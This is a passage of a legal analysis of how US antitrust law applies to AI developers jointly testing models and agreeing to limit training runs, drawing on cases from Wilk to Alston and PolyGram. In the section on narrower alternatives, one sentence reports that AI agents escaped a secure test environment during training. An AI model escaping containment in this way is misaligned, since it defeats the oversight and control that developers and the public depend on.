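The developers would do better to argue that safety is part of what their customers buy. Stevens himself included safety among the things that competition improves. *The Alston Case*, a law review article, lists price, quality and output as the values that antitrust law has long recognized. If joint testing produces models that make fewer dangerous mistakes for the companies using them, the venture has improved quality in the ordinary sense.

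Safety can be defended as product quality only when customers care about the danger being reduced. A bank that uses a model to write software gains little from knowing that the model cannot help a stranger build a biological weapon. Suppose that releasing a model early is worth $100 million to its customers but causes an expected $150 million of harm to everyone else. A delay would leave the world $50 million better off, but it would count as a $100 million loss in the market for models. This argument is therefore hardest to make for catastrophic risks, which are the strongest moral reason for a pause.

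Economists call harm to outsiders an externality and treat it as a market failure, meaning that free competition gives a poor result. Felstead's March 2026 article in Lawfare describes a similar problem, a race to the bottom in which pressure to ship products quickly overrides spending on safety. The developers could argue that an agreement that corrects a market failure makes the market work better and so promotes competition.

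The argument works when the market failure is a lack of information. If customers cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one, developers have little reason to compete on safety, and a venture that publishes test results gives them a reason to do so. But clause 4 gives customers no information, so it could correct only the harm to outsiders, by limiting customers to less than they would choose to buy. A defense on that ground again rests on the premise that competition is the problem.

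The Supreme Court rejected a related defense in *Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). Dentists had agreed not to send x-rays to insurers who wanted to check whether treatment was necessary, and argued this protected patients. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* (2021) quotes Einer Elhauge and Damien Geradin, who explain that the dentists were in effect claiming that informed consumers would choose badly.

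### The doctors and the chiropractors

One appeals court has let defendants rely on a value other than competition. In 1963 the American Medical Association (AMA) set up a Committee on Quackery, which worked to eliminate chiropractic. The AMA's ethical code forbade doctors to associate professionally with "unscientific practitioners", and in 1966 its delegates labeled chiropractic an unscientific cult. The code then barred doctors from referring patients to chiropractors, accepting patients from them or teaching at chiropractic colleges. Four chiropractors sued in 1976.

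A jury found for the AMA. In *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983), the Seventh Circuit ordered a new trial because the instructions had let the jury weigh the doctors' motives too freely. But it also created what became known as the patient-care defense. If the chiropractors proved harm to competition, the AMA could still win by proving four things:

1. It was genuinely concerned about scientific method in the care of its members' own patients.
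2. That concern was objectively reasonable.
3. The concern was its dominant motive.
4. It could not have met the concern adequately in a way that restricted competition less.

The court distinguished concern for a doctor's own patients from concern for the public. A doctor may refuse to treat a patient alongside someone the doctor considers a quack. Doctors who want to protect the public from quacks may lobby the legislature, but they may not organize economic pressure against a licensed profession, however sincere and well informed they are.

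The AMA lost the second trial. The judge accepted that the AMA was sincere but found that the committee had seen evidence that chiropractors treated some problems, such as back injuries, better than doctors did. The AMA also offered no evidence that a milder measure, such as educating the public, would have failed. The Seventh Circuit upheld the judgment in *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (Manion, 1990).

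The AMA also argued that the boycott corrected a market failure, because patients cannot judge medical care for themselves and the boycott showed them which practitioners were scientific. Manion found this "not unpersuasive in the abstract". But the AMA's economist had not studied how patients understood the boycott or whether they were confused to begin with, and testified that nobody could measure the boycott's benefits. Developers who say that customers cannot judge a model's safety would need better evidence.

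The patient-care defense is unlikely to justify clause 4. The Seventh Circuit created it for a profession with duties to individual patients, and Manion acknowledged that later Supreme Court decisions may have cast doubt on it. Even if the defense is still good law and extends to AI companies, it fits clause 2 best, because a developer has some responsibility for what it sells to its own users. Clause 4 is meant to protect the public, which is the motive the Seventh Circuit excluded.

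### Safety standards and the disagreement of 2026

Rivals may still cooperate on safety in other ways. In a footnote to the engineers' case, Stevens noted that courts had upheld marketing restraints related to product safety. He said such a restraint must not harm competition and must be ancillary to a broader aim of keeping people safe or avoiding liability claims. Most of what a pause would do fails the first condition.

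Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, would not yet have decided whether benefits other than competition can ever justify a restraint. He pointed out that a medical association's minimum standards of competence may reduce the number of doctors and still be important to the profession. He voted against the Society anyway because its rule was "grossly overbroad", banning price comparisons even when the client had given every engineer full details of the job. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* concludes that the decision left room for some narrow forms of professional self-regulation but set no clear rule for them.

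A common testing standard could probably be justified on that ground. If the venture publishes what a sound test involves and which models have passed, buyers can still choose a model that failed or was never tested.

Antitrust specialists disagree about how much further the law goes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) published unsigned answers from a panel asked about AI companies that agree to slow the rollout of new capabilities. Several thought existing law could already separate genuine safety cooperation from naked restraints. One objected that even this concedes too much, because it invites agencies and perhaps courts to offset lost competition with benefits of another kind. This specialist thought that the engineers' case arguably forbids such weighing, that the agencies lack the expertise for it, and that it would lead to other social and economic goals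 being considered too.

Another panelist recalled that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Hardly anyone wanted Congress to write an exemption, although the Supreme Court tells industries that want special treatment to ask Congress for it. Most preferred guidance from the agencies. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, had asked the agencies in May for clear safe harbors for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The International Center for Law & Economics argued that most of the harm from legal uncertainty goes unseen because it comes from companies never starting collaborations.

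The specialist who objected to weighing the risk of catastrophe against lost competition has the better reading of the cases. After *Alston*, a judge who weighed them would be going against the Supreme Court's instructions. The more optimistic panelists may still be right about joint testing and shared research, which reduce competition only a little. Agency guidance would be useful for those activities, but it could not make public safety a defense in a private lawsuit.

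### What the colleges could not limit

The NCAA's roughly 1,100 member colleges had agreed to limit what they gave their athletes. Some of the limits concerned education, such as scholarships for graduate or vocational school, tutoring and paid internships after an athlete had finished playing. Current and former football and basketball players sued. After a ten-day trial, the district judge worked through the three steps of the rule of reason:

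1. **Harm.** The NCAA controlled almost the whole market for top college players, and its rules kept their compensation below what colleges would have offered in competition. The NCAA barely disputed this. Most plaintiffs do not get so far. A group of professors counted 897 rule-of-reason cases since 1977 and found that courts had disposed of 809 because the plaintiff failed to show harm.
2. **Justification.** The NCAA said that fans value amateur sport as something different from professional sport. The judge found that it had no consistent definition of amateurism and little evidence about fans. Its economist had interviewed people connected with the NCAA and its colleges, chosen by its own lawyers. The judge accepted only that unlimited payments unrelated to education might put fans off.
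3. **Alternatives.** The players proved that the NCAA could keep its fans while allowing educational benefits, since nobody would mistake a graduate scholarship for a professional's salary. They could not prove the same for payments that resemble salaries.

The judge's injunction was correspondingly narrow. The NCAA could no longer limit the educational benefits that athletes received from colleges and conferences, the regional leagues colleges belong to. It could still forbid salaries and propose a definition of what counts as educational. It could also cap cash awards for academic achievement, as long as the cap was no lower than the one for athletic awards, then $5,980 a year. Individual conferences could still adopt stricter rules. An athlete who disliked one conference's limits could choose among the 31 others in the NCAA's top division, but had no alternative to the NCAA.

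The Supreme Court upheld the injunction but did not rule on the limits that had survived the trial, because the players no longer challenged them. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that those limits also raised serious questions. He considered it circular to say that colleges may refuse to pay athletes because the defining feature of college sport is that athletes are unpaid.

Alston left open whether a court can count a benefit in one market against harm in another, a question that matters for AI safety. The NCAA's rules harmed athletes, who sell their labor, while the supposed benefit went to fans, who buy tickets and watch on television. Both sides accepted that a court could make this comparison, so the Court expressed no view. If it is uncertain whether benefits to the colleges' own customers count, developers will find it even harder to get a court to count benefits to people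 who are in no market with them.

### How closely a limit must fit

The NCAA complained that the trial judge had required it to prove that its rules were the least restrictive way to preserve demand for college sports. Gorsuch agreed that such a requirement would be wrong. He quoted Bork's opinion in *Rothery* and warned that a skilled lawyer can nearly always imagine a less restrictive alternative to what a venture did. Judges who accepted every such suggestion would discourage useful ventures and become "central planners", a role they are badly suited to. The NCAA lost because the judge had found its rules "patently and inexplicably stricter than is necessary".

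At this last step, the plaintiff must prove that a substantially less restrictive arrangement would still achieve the benefit the defendants have shown. Defendants carry the burden at the threshold, where they must show that a restraint is reasonably necessary to their venture, and in the patient-care defense, where the AMA had to prove that no less restrictive measure would suffice.

How hard the plaintiff's task is depends largely on what the defendants prove. If developers prove only that customers value tested models, the task is easy, because the plaintiff needs to find just one less restrictive way of getting models tested. If a limit does not contribute to the benefit they have proved, the plaintiff can propose dropping it.

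The NCAA also asked for quick approval because it was a joint venture whose members must cooperate. Gorsuch accepted that ventures often do things better or more cheaply than their members could alone, and that courts should be slow to condemn them. But quick approval suits a venture as small as Atlas, the van line in *Rothery*, whereas the NCAA had monopoly power as a buyer of athletes' services. The disputed limits were also not needed to put on a game. The example venture could likewise keep testing models without clause 4.

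Gorsuch also rejected the NCAA's attempt to define its product by its own restraint, so the members could not justify clause 4 by describing their product as "models developed at a careful pace".

### Narrower arrangements than clause 4

If a court accepts that the venture gives customers safer models and asks whether clause 4 is much stricter than that benefit requires, a plaintiff could propose at least four alternatives.

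Under clause 2 alone, a member would wait up to 60 days to release a model while the venture tests it. Customers would get tested models, and every member could keep training larger ones. If tested models are the only benefit the members have proved, clause 2 is enough to provide it.

The members would answer that some dangers arise before release. Fortune reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had escaped from a secure test environment. Delaying release would not prevent such an incident. But the members would have to show that preventing these incidents benefits customers, and that limiting the size of training runs would prevent them. Better security during training might prevent them while restricting competition much less.

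Under clause 3, when a model fails a test, work stops at its developer and at members with similar models. Suppose the venture finds two serious faults in a year, and each affects two members and takes six weeks to fix. Clause 3 would then interrupt work for 24 developer-weeks. Clause 4 would restrict all four members for the whole year, or 208 developer-weeks, but would block only their larger runs.

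The best argument for clause 4 is that a test comes too late if a dangerous ability first appears in a model larger than any that exists. Clause 3 would not prevent anyone from training that model. But clause 4 also addresses this problem poorly, because it expires after 12 months whether or not anyone has learned how to train larger models safely. It also allows members to build more capable models with better methods, as long as they use no more computing power than before.

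Tying each member's limit to its own largest run so far is even harder to justify. If one member has trained a model with 100 units and another has never gone beyond 60, the limit bars the second from training a model with 80, even if the first member's larger model passed every test. Testing would show whether the second member's model was more dangerous. A common ceiling of 100 would keep all members within the range the group has already explored and let the smaller ones catch up. As drafted, clause 4 also protects the leader's position for a year, and a court could well find that inexplicably strict.

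In a milder form of the mutual auditor version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, each developer would sign a separate contract with the same independent evaluator, promising to stop work on its own models that fail. A developer would not have to stop when a rival's model fails, so no company's output would depend on another's test. Customers would still get comparable results from a tester that the developers do not control.

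The contracts would not assure a developer that its rivals will also slow down, because any rival could refuse to sign or let its contract lapse. Whether a court would hold this against the alternative depends on whether it counts the assurance itself as a benefit. The same problem arises with the mildest arrangement.

**Each developer's own published threshold.** A developer could announce what test result would make it stop training, and then keep its word. If it decides this alone, there is no agreement and Section 1 does not apply. Stevens wrote that an engineer could refuse on his own to discuss a price before he understood the job. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that even the subscribers suing over the alleged slowdown do not object to a company slowing down on its own, only to what they call the "shortcut" of replacing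 individual accountability with collective restraint.

The developers would argue that individual thresholds are less effective, because a company that stops alone loses its lead to one that does not. In a July 2026 statement cited in the lawsuit, senior employees of several laboratories mentioned the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. This is probably true, and it is the main practical reason for wanting clause 4. But it means that clause 4 is necessary because of competition. The plaintiff's alternative has to match only benefits that the law recognizes, and under the engineers' case, relief from competition is not one of them.

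Individual thresholds are a weaker substitute where the members have proved a different benefit, such as letting customers compare models by a common safety rating. Four companies with four private thresholds would not provide that rating, but the independent evaluator would, and so would the venture without clause 4.

### Developers outside the venture

A limit on training may also fail to achieve its purpose if other developers keep going, and in the example the outsiders have promised nothing. Suppose the members' largest training run took 100 units of computing, while the outsiders' largest took 60 and doubles in size every six months. The outsiders would pass 100 after about four and a half months and reach 240 by the end of the year. For the last seven and a half months of the year, clause 4 would hold the members back without preventing anyone else from training larger models.

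The members might reply that an imperfect limit can still be useful. Four and a half months could be enough to fix a serious fault, and fewer companies working at the largest scale may mean fewer accidents. Gorsuch rejected a least-restrictive-means test, which suggests that a court should not demand perfection. But Anthropic's warning about the least cautious developers, which Felstead quotes, could apply to any outsider that catches up. The members would therefore need evidence about the outsiders, such as how far behind they are and how carefully they test.

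That evidence could hurt the members at the first step of the rule of reason, because they cannot easily argue both that outsiders will replace the output they withhold and that nobody will build what they have agreed not to build. If the outsiders are close behind, customers can soon turn to them, which weakens the plaintiff's proof of harm but also the claim that clause 4 keeps dangerous models from existing. If the outsiders are far behind, clause 4 may well delay such models, but customers cannot turn to anyone else for a year.

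Clauses 1 and 2 do not have this problem, because whatever outsiders do, a member's customers benefit from a tested model and the members need to protect their secrets from one another. Clause 3 has part of the problem, because fixing a fault in one's own model is worthwhile even if outsiders carry on, but the delay will not keep the dangerous ability out of the world if an outsider develops it in the meantime.

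If the members persuaded every outsider to join voluntarily, clause 4 would work better as a safety measure, but the agreement would cover the whole market and leave customers no independent supplier. If some outsiders refused, the members might press chip makers or cloud companies not to serve them. That would add a boycott to the limit on output, and the members' defense would be a general concern for public safety, which the Seventh Circuit rejected in *Wilk*.

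## The Three Tenors and airline alliance cases: how courts detect a cartel inside a joint venture

A sham joint venture exists only in name, or does very little, and serves to cover an agreement not to compete. Nobody claimed that Texaco and Shell's venture was a sham in *Dagher*, the gasoline case, but four AI developers would probably face that claim if they founded a safety laboratory and agreed in the same year to stop training larger models. A genuine venture can also be a problem if one of its restrictions goes further than its work requires. The main cases on these two problems concern roller bearings, opera recordings and flights from Boston and New York.

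### Timken and the "joint venture" label

By 1909 the Timken Roller Bearing Company, an Ohio maker of antifriction bearings, had agreed with a British manufacturer to divide the world's markets. In 1927 Timken and an English businessman named Dewar bought the British company, and in 1928 they founded a French one. The three companies kept to separate territories, fixed the prices of goods that one sold in another's territory, and cooperated to shut out other competitors.

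When the government sued, Timken argued that these restraints were ancillary to its joint venture with Dewar. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Timken Roller Bearing Co. v. United States* (1951). Justice Hugo Black doubted that the restraints were incidental to anything legitimate, because the trial judge had found that the companies' dominant purpose was to avoid all competition. He added that the restraints would be illegal either way. Companies could not justify suppressing competition "by labeling the project a 'joint venture'", he wrote, because perhaps every agreement in restraint of trade could be called one.

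Timken also said it was protecting its trademark. But the agreements covered bearings with or without the Timken name, so they went well beyond what a trademark protects.

Timken's businesses were real. In *United States v. Timken Roller Bearing Co* (1949), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio recorded more than 16,500 employees at the American company and about 2,400 at the British one. The timing was a bigger problem for Timken's defense, because the companies had divided the world's markets 18 years before Timken and Dewar bought the British firm and could hardly have done so for the sake of that purchase.

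In *Timken*, Black did not ask whether each restraint made the venture more productive, as Bork and Easterbrook later would, and *Copperweld* has since limited what he wrote about companies under common ownership. But the Court did distinguish the venture from the restraints in its remedy. Three justices wanted Timken to sell its shares in the foreign companies, but the majority let it keep them while requiring the division of markets to end.

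### The Three Tenors' third album

The opera singers José Carreras, Plácido Domingo and Luciano Pavarotti gave concerts together at the soccer World Cups of 1990, 1994 and 1998. PolyGram sold the recording of the first concert, which became the best-selling classical album of all time, and Warner sold the recording of the second. When Warner's album came out in 1994, PolyGram advertised the older one and cut its price. Sales of the older album in the second half of that year rose by more than 250% from a year earlier.

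The companies decided to sell the third recording together. Pavarotti was under exclusive contract to a PolyGram label, and when Warner asked for his release, PolyGram proposed a joint project instead. Under their December 1997 contract, Warner would sell the new album in the United States and PolyGram would sell it everywhere else. They would split the $18 million advance to the concert's promoter and share all profits and losses equally. According to the opinion attached to the Federal Trade Commission's 2003 *Final Order*, the contract left the two older albums outside the venture and expressly allowed each company to keep selling its own.

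PolyGram and Warner at first planned to use the publicity for the new concert to sell their old recordings. Then they worried that cheap copies of the old albums would take sales from the new one. In March 1998 they agreed on what they called a moratorium, under which neither would discount or advertise its old album around the time of the release. The agreement nearly collapsed when Warner's overseas division, apparently unaware of it, announced a discount campaign and PolyGram threatened to retaliate. In June the companies learned that the new concert would repeat much of the earlier programs, which made the old albums even closer substitutes for the new one. They renewed the moratorium, to run from August 1 to October 15.

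The companies' lawyers found out about the moratorium in late July. Both companies then disowned it in writing, but their executives privately assured one another that they would keep to it, and both companies largely did.

The Commission issued complaints in 2001. Warner settled, while PolyGram lost before the Commission and appealed to the D.C. Circuit. In *Polygram Holding, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Chief Judge Douglas Ginsburg (2005) upheld the Commission's decision without applying the per se rule. He reasoned that a court may presume a restraint unlawful if it bears a "close family resemblance" to a practice that courts already condemn. The defendant must then explain why the restraint is unlikely to hurt consumers, or identify a benefit that could plausibly offset the harm. A promise by competitors not to discount or advertise closely resembles price fixing, so the Commission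 did not first have to prove that anyone had paid more for an album.

### Why the free-riding defense failed

PolyGram's one justification was that, without the moratorium, each company would use the joint advertising for the new album to sell its own old one. Both would then promote the new album less, and they might never make another. An article published by the law firm WilmerHale similarly describes the aim as encouraging each company to put all its Three Tenors promotion into the launch. PolyGram compared itself to the two retailers in *Polk Bros.*, who shared a building and promised not to sell each other's goods there.

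Ginsburg found the argument plausible at first glance, since a shopper who sees an advertisement for the new album may well buy an older, cheaper one instead. But he considered this ordinary competition from products "that were not part of the joint undertaking". If it counted as free riding, PolyGram and Warner could have justified a temporary halt to discounts on all their records to concentrate on the tenors.

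He borrowed an example from the Commission. When General Motors advertises a new SUV, other manufacturers probably sell a few more SUVs too. General Motors still may not offer them a share of its profits in return for a promise not to discount their existing models. It also could not do so if it had developed the new model jointly with one of them.

The covenant in *Polk Bros.* applied only to the site that the two retailers had developed together, while the moratorium applied to albums that each company had been selling for years without the other's help. The distinction is less clear than Ginsburg suggests, because Atlas, the van line in *Rothery*, was allowed to restrict business that its agents did for themselves. But those agents had been using Atlas's equipment and name, whereas PolyGram needed nothing from the joint venture to sell its 1990 album.

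The facts did not support the defense either. The Commission found that the moratorium had neither changed how much the companies promoted the new album nor made another album more likely. In 1999 Sony released a Three Tenors Christmas album without any limit on how PolyGram and Warner marketed their older ones. Ginsburg did not rely on this evidence. He held that a restraint is not justified merely because it makes a new product more profitable, even if the product would lose money without it.

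### American and JetBlue

In July 2020 American Airlines, the largest airline in the world, announced an alliance with JetBlue, a smaller airline known for undercutting its rivals. They would plan most of their flights to and from Boston and New York as if they were one airline. They pooled their airport gates and their slots, which are federal permissions to take off or land at a certain time and are very scarce in New York. They also sold seats on each other's planes and shared revenue, so that neither would mind which of them a passenger chose. The contracts would last at least seven years. Formally, each airline still set its own fares and capacity.

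The Department of Transportation closed its review of the alliance in January 2021, after the airlines promised to give up some slots and meet growth targets in New York. That September the Department of Justice and several states sued anyway. The Department of Transportation then explained that it had neither approved nor disapproved the alliance. Developers who negotiate safety commitments with one federal agency could likewise still face an antitrust suit from another.

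After a month-long trial, Judge Leo Sorokin (2023), in *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, ruled that the alliance violated Section 1. He found that the airlines had stopped competing in the region and were dividing routes between them. In at least 13 markets served from LaGuardia, one of the two had withdrawn and left the route to the other. The plan for the busy route between Boston and LaGuardia shows the effect on capacity:

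| Period | American's daily flights | JetBlue's daily flights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| From the start of 2022 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| From summer 2022 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

Passengers who wanted a direct flight could now choose between two airlines instead of three. On routes they both still served, the partners no longer offered competing flights at the same time of day.

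Judge Sorokin found that much of the New York growth the airlines cited came at the expense of other cities, because each airline had a limited number of planes. American had taken planes out of Philadelphia, and JetBlue had revised or paused plans for Fort Lauderdale. One internal document showed American's flying time up by 8% in the alliance's region and down by 12% in the rest of its network. The airlines said they would add flights when new planes arrived, but the judge saw no proof that the alliance had enlarged either fleet.

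The main benefit American and JetBlue claimed was that together they could compete better with Delta. Judge Sorokin answered that antitrust law does not aim to make individual competitors larger or more powerful. American appealed, and in *United States v. American Airlines Group Inc*, Judge William Kayatta (2024) of the First Circuit agreed that the airlines had to show a benefit to consumers or to the competitive process, not just to themselves.

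The airlines' other claims failed for lack of evidence. Their figures for new routes and extra flights came from their own slide decks, which cited no reliable sources. American's slots were better used under the alliance, but JetBlue had been trying to lease some of them before the alliance existed. The last claimed benefit was more flexible loyalty benefits for frequent flyers. American already provided similar benefits through a West Coast arrangement with Alaska Airlines, which involved no joint scheduling and which American called a success. The plaintiffs therefore had a less restrictive alternative that was already operating.

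American also argued that the trial judge should have been slower to condemn a joint venture. Kayatta responded that "one could describe price fixing as a joint venture." The alliance had not created a new product, since the airlines were still selling flights from one place to another. American did not dispute the finding that dividing the routes was "central, not ancillary", or directly challenge the judge's other findings of fact. This limits the decision as a precedent, because the appeals court never had to decide how it would treat a closer case.

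JetBlue had left the alliance soon after the trial court's ruling, but American took the case to the Supreme Court. Its lawyer warned that the decision "threatens to wreak havoc on productive collaborations", according to The Hill's *Supreme Court refuses American Airlines's bid to validate JetBlue alliance*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* shows that the government still defended the ruling after the change of administration. The Court declined to hear the case on June 30, 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. Supreme Court rejects American Airlines appeal of ruling barring JetBlue alliance* (2025). The First Circuit's decision therefore stands, but it does not bind courts in other parts of the country.

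### The signs courts look for

No court has turned these cases into a formal checklist, but the judges looked at much the same things:

1. **Real contributions.** The partners should put something substantial into the venture. The Federal Trade Commission ordered PolyGram not to make similar agreements with competitors, but exempted recordings to which each company contributes "significant assets", such as technology, factories, distribution networks or artists' services. The list does not require a separate staff.
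2. **A new product or service.** PolyGram and Warner's venture produced a new album, and nobody challenged that part of their agreement. American and JetBlue mostly rearranged flights that they already offered.
3. **The order of events.** Timken's division of markets came long before the venture that supposedly required it. PolyGram's moratorium came three months after a contract that had left both companies free to market their old albums.
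4. **The reach of the limit.** A limit on products outside the venture is suspect, and so is one that continues after the venture no longer needs it.
5. **Documents and conduct.** A plan prepared for American and JetBlue spoke of "only having 1 carrier in 1 market". There was also evidence that they stopped work on one model schedule because its results might weaken their "regulatory case".

Adding a restraint after a venture has begun is weaker evidence of a cartel than it seems, since Atlas also added its restraint to an existing network and won. A restraint's length can also mislead. PolyGram and Warner's original contract barred both from releasing any other Three Tenors recording for four years, except under the agreement. The Commission did not challenge this promise, which at least protected the joint album from new recordings by the partners. The moratorium was unlawful even though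 it lasted only about ten weeks.

The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that favors strong enforcement, draws on *General Leaseways* (1984) to judge how far a restraint may reach. In that Seventh Circuit case about an association of truck-leasing companies, Judge Richard Posner looked for an "organic connection" between the restraint and what the joint enterprise needed, and did not find one. The Institute wants the federal agencies to make this connection a threshold question in new guidelines, so that a cartel cannot escape the per se rule by attaching its agreement to a lawful deal.

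The American Antitrust Institute also suggests a practical way to tell whether a limit and a venture are separable. McDonald's dropped its ban on hiring from other restaurants and carried on franchising, which in the Institute's view proves that the franchises never needed the ban. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a venture may need protection at the start that it can do without later, as in *Polk Bros.*

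Conduct can also undermine the safeguards in a contract. Under the revenue-sharing formula, JetBlue owed American more than $200 million for 2021. American accepted $27 million, and the airlines did not amend the contract. As Kayatta recounts, the trial judge took this as a reason to doubt that other terms of the alliance would keep the airlines competing. Similarly, members of a testing body who let one another skip tests would struggle to convince a judge that their limits exist for the sake of testing.

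### A letterhead and a quarterly meeting

Suppose the four developers agree in March on clause 4, the 12-month limit on the size of training runs. In May, on their lawyers' advice, they register the example venture. It holds a quarterly meeting at which each member gives a talk about safety, but it has no employees or computers and has never tested a model.

This version fails because the venture is a sham. The members have contributed nothing of substance, and they could hold their talks just as well without limiting anyone's training. Since clause 4 came first, they also cannot say they adopted it to solve a problem in the venture's work. A judge would probably treat clause 4 as if the developers had signed it without the rest of the agreement, which makes it a naked restraint and exposes it to the per se rule. The quarterly meeting could even hurt them, because if the members use it to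 report the size of their training runs, a plaintiff will describe it as their way of checking for cheating.

A small staff would not by itself make the venture a sham. Many real laboratories start with a few people, and PolyGram and Warner's joint album was genuine even though they sold it through their existing companies. If each developer had committed researchers and computing to the venture, and tests were about to begin, a judge could well accept it as real. But hiring three people to write a report would not justify clause 4, because writing a report doesn't require anyone to stop training.

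The developers may be sincere. They might say openly that the venture is a formality and that they want to pause because they fear what they are building. That would answer an accusation of deceit, but clause 4 would still have no joint project to serve.

### Two hundred staff and an active test program

In the other version, the venture has 200 staff and its own computers. It tests 24 models a year and develops new testing methods, work the members could not easily do separately. Clause 4 is in the founding contract. A plaintiff would struggle to call this venture a sham, but could still attack clause 4 for overreach.

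Clause 4 restricts the members' own training, which is outside the venture's core activity of testing and research. In this respect it resembles the moratorium on the old albums. It also applies regardless of the test results. It does not prevent free riding, because a developer that trains a larger model with its own computers and methods takes nothing from the laboratory.

The members' best argument would be that the laboratory's staff need time, say six months, to develop reliable tests for models larger than any that exist. This would connect the limit to the venture's work, but it would justify six months at most, whereas clause 4 lasts for 12. It also would not explain why each member's limit depends on its own largest run. The laboratory probably does not need any limit on training for this purpose, because it could refuse to certify larger models until its tests were ready.

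Under *PolyGram*, the members could not instead defend clause 4 by arguing that they would never have paid for a laboratory without a year's break from competing to build larger models. A restraint on existing competition is not justified merely because it makes a new venture worth the investment. A plaintiff could also point out that the laboratory is due to continue after clause 4 expires, so the members expect it to work without the clause. The members could reply that the first year was different, but they would need records from the founding negotiations to prove it.

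A court that followed *PolyGram* would ask the members to justify clause 4, but not the laboratory itself. They might object that no court has experience with limits on computing, so clause 4 doesn't resemble any practice that courts already presume harmful. A plaintiff would answer that it resembles an agreement to limit output. If the judge was unsure, the plaintiff would have to prove harm in more detail, which is easier against companies with 80% of the market.

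The founding documents could make the outcome much worse. If the developers wrote in a memo that they wanted a pause and chose a laboratory as the easiest way to defend it, a judge could find that clause 4 was the main purpose and the testing was secondary. The case would then look more like that of American and JetBlue, whose entire alliance the court ended. The judge might still let the laboratory continue without clause 4, because its tests would be useful in a way that most of the alliance's claimed benefits were not.

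Unlike the members of the letterhead venture, the members of a venture with a real laboratory would therefore probably get a chance to justify clause 4. But after *Alston* they could not rely on public safety alone, and would still have to show that the clause helps the laboratory's work or benefits customers.

The developers could more easily defend a narrower limit, such as a rule that no member may advertise a model as safe for use in hospitals until the laboratory has tested it for that use. Members could still train models of any size, and the rule would protect the value of the laboratory's tests. The Federal Trade Commission's order against PolyGram made a comparable exception. It let the company follow written industry codes against marketing to children any recording that carried a parental warning, if the codes were reasonably tailored to that aim. The exception meant only that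 following such a code would not violate the order, and it concerned advertising, not how many recordings a company could make.

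## The smog case (1969) and Princo (2010): research partners accused of holding technology back

Partners in a genuine research venture may still want to slow some of the research or keep a result off the market. In 1969, the U.S. Department of Justice accused American carmakers of doing this with devices to reduce smog. Philips and Sony faced a similar accusation over recordable compact discs, in a patent dispute that ended in 2010. These are the closest American cases to clause 3 of the example venture, which stops work on a model that fails a test and on similar models.

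### The carmakers' joint program

In the early 1950s scientists found that cars contributed to the smog in Los Angeles, and California officials pressed the carmakers to act. The companies started a joint program to measure emissions, develop devices to reduce them and work out how to test the devices. In 1955 they agreed to share their patents on such devices without royalties, and they exchanged technical information on the same terms.

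General Motors' *Brief in Opposition to Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970), filed jointly with the other carmakers in a later lawsuit, explains why they cooperated. A pollution control made a car more expensive and could affect the engine but did not make the car easier to sell, so no carmaker had the usual competitive reason to develop one. AI developers have the same problem with catastrophic risks.

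In January 1969 the Department of Justice sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The department alleged that they had conspired to end competition in developing, making and installing pollution controls, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1969). It also alleged that they had stopped competing to buy patents on such controls from other companies. The federal government had encouraged the carmakers to work together, according to TIME's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, but the department now said they had used their cooperation to impede pollution control.

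Fifteen states later sued in language that General Motors considered much the same. The State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970) alleges a conspiracy, beginning in 1953, in which the carmakers agreed to install new devices only on a common date and to limit publicity about their research. They also allegedly agreed that if an outside inventor licensed a patent to one of them, the others would get equally good terms.

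The main example was a device that fed unburned gasoline from the crankcase, the housing at the bottom of the engine, back into the engine. It cost the buyer $5 to $10. The carmakers had fitted crankcase controls to cars sold in California since the 1961 model year. According to the complaint, they agreed in 1961 not to install the device in the rest of the country until the 1963 models, though they could have done so for the 1962 models and at least some of them were willing. The states also alleged that in late 1962 and 1963 the carmakers agreed to delay an improved version, which California had indicated it would require.

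TIME reported that the Department of Justice also accused car executives of falsely claiming it was technologically impossible to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models. The carmakers fitted the controls after all, the department said, only because companies outside the industry had developed similar devices. If this is true, competition can speed up safety work even when customers will not pay for it. Regulators cannot easily require something that a whole industry calls impossible until one company shows it can be built.

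The carmakers denied the allegations. They pointed out that they had introduced crankcase controls before any law required them, though this does not rebut the charge that they agreed to wait a year. Chrysler warned that the lawsuit would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution.

### A decree without a trial

The case never went to trial. A grand jury had investigated the carmakers for 18 months without indicting anyone. After eight months of negotiation, the parties settled through a consent decree, a court order that both sides agree to. Judge Jesse Curtis approved it in October 1969, and the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed his decision the following March.

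The State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970) reprints the decree. The decree barred the carmakers from agreeing to limit the development or sale of pollution controls, to delay installing them, or to "otherwise restrain individual decisions as to installation dates". They could no longer exchange confidential applied research on the devices or agree to restrict publicity about it. They had to leave the 1955 agreement and license the patents it covered royalty-free to anyone who asked. They could not jointly tell a regulator how soon they could meet a standard unless the regulator had authorized a joint statement in writing.

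The decree still allowed the carmakers to share basic research into the causes of emissions and how to control them. They could also work together on test methods, and exchange results from tests on nearly finished devices if testing was the only purpose. An AI venture that develops tests and runs them on its members' models does much the same thing.

In 1981 the Department of Justice and the carmakers agreed to relax the decree. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California set their agreement aside in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1981) because they had skipped the public procedure required by law. A year later Curtis approved a new version, the court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), which was to last five years. It dropped the ban on exchanging confidential research and expressly permitted lawful joint research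 and development, but it kept the ban on agreements to delay installation. By then the government was much friendlier to joint research, which Congress would protect by statute two years later, but the department still treated an agreed delay as a separate matter.

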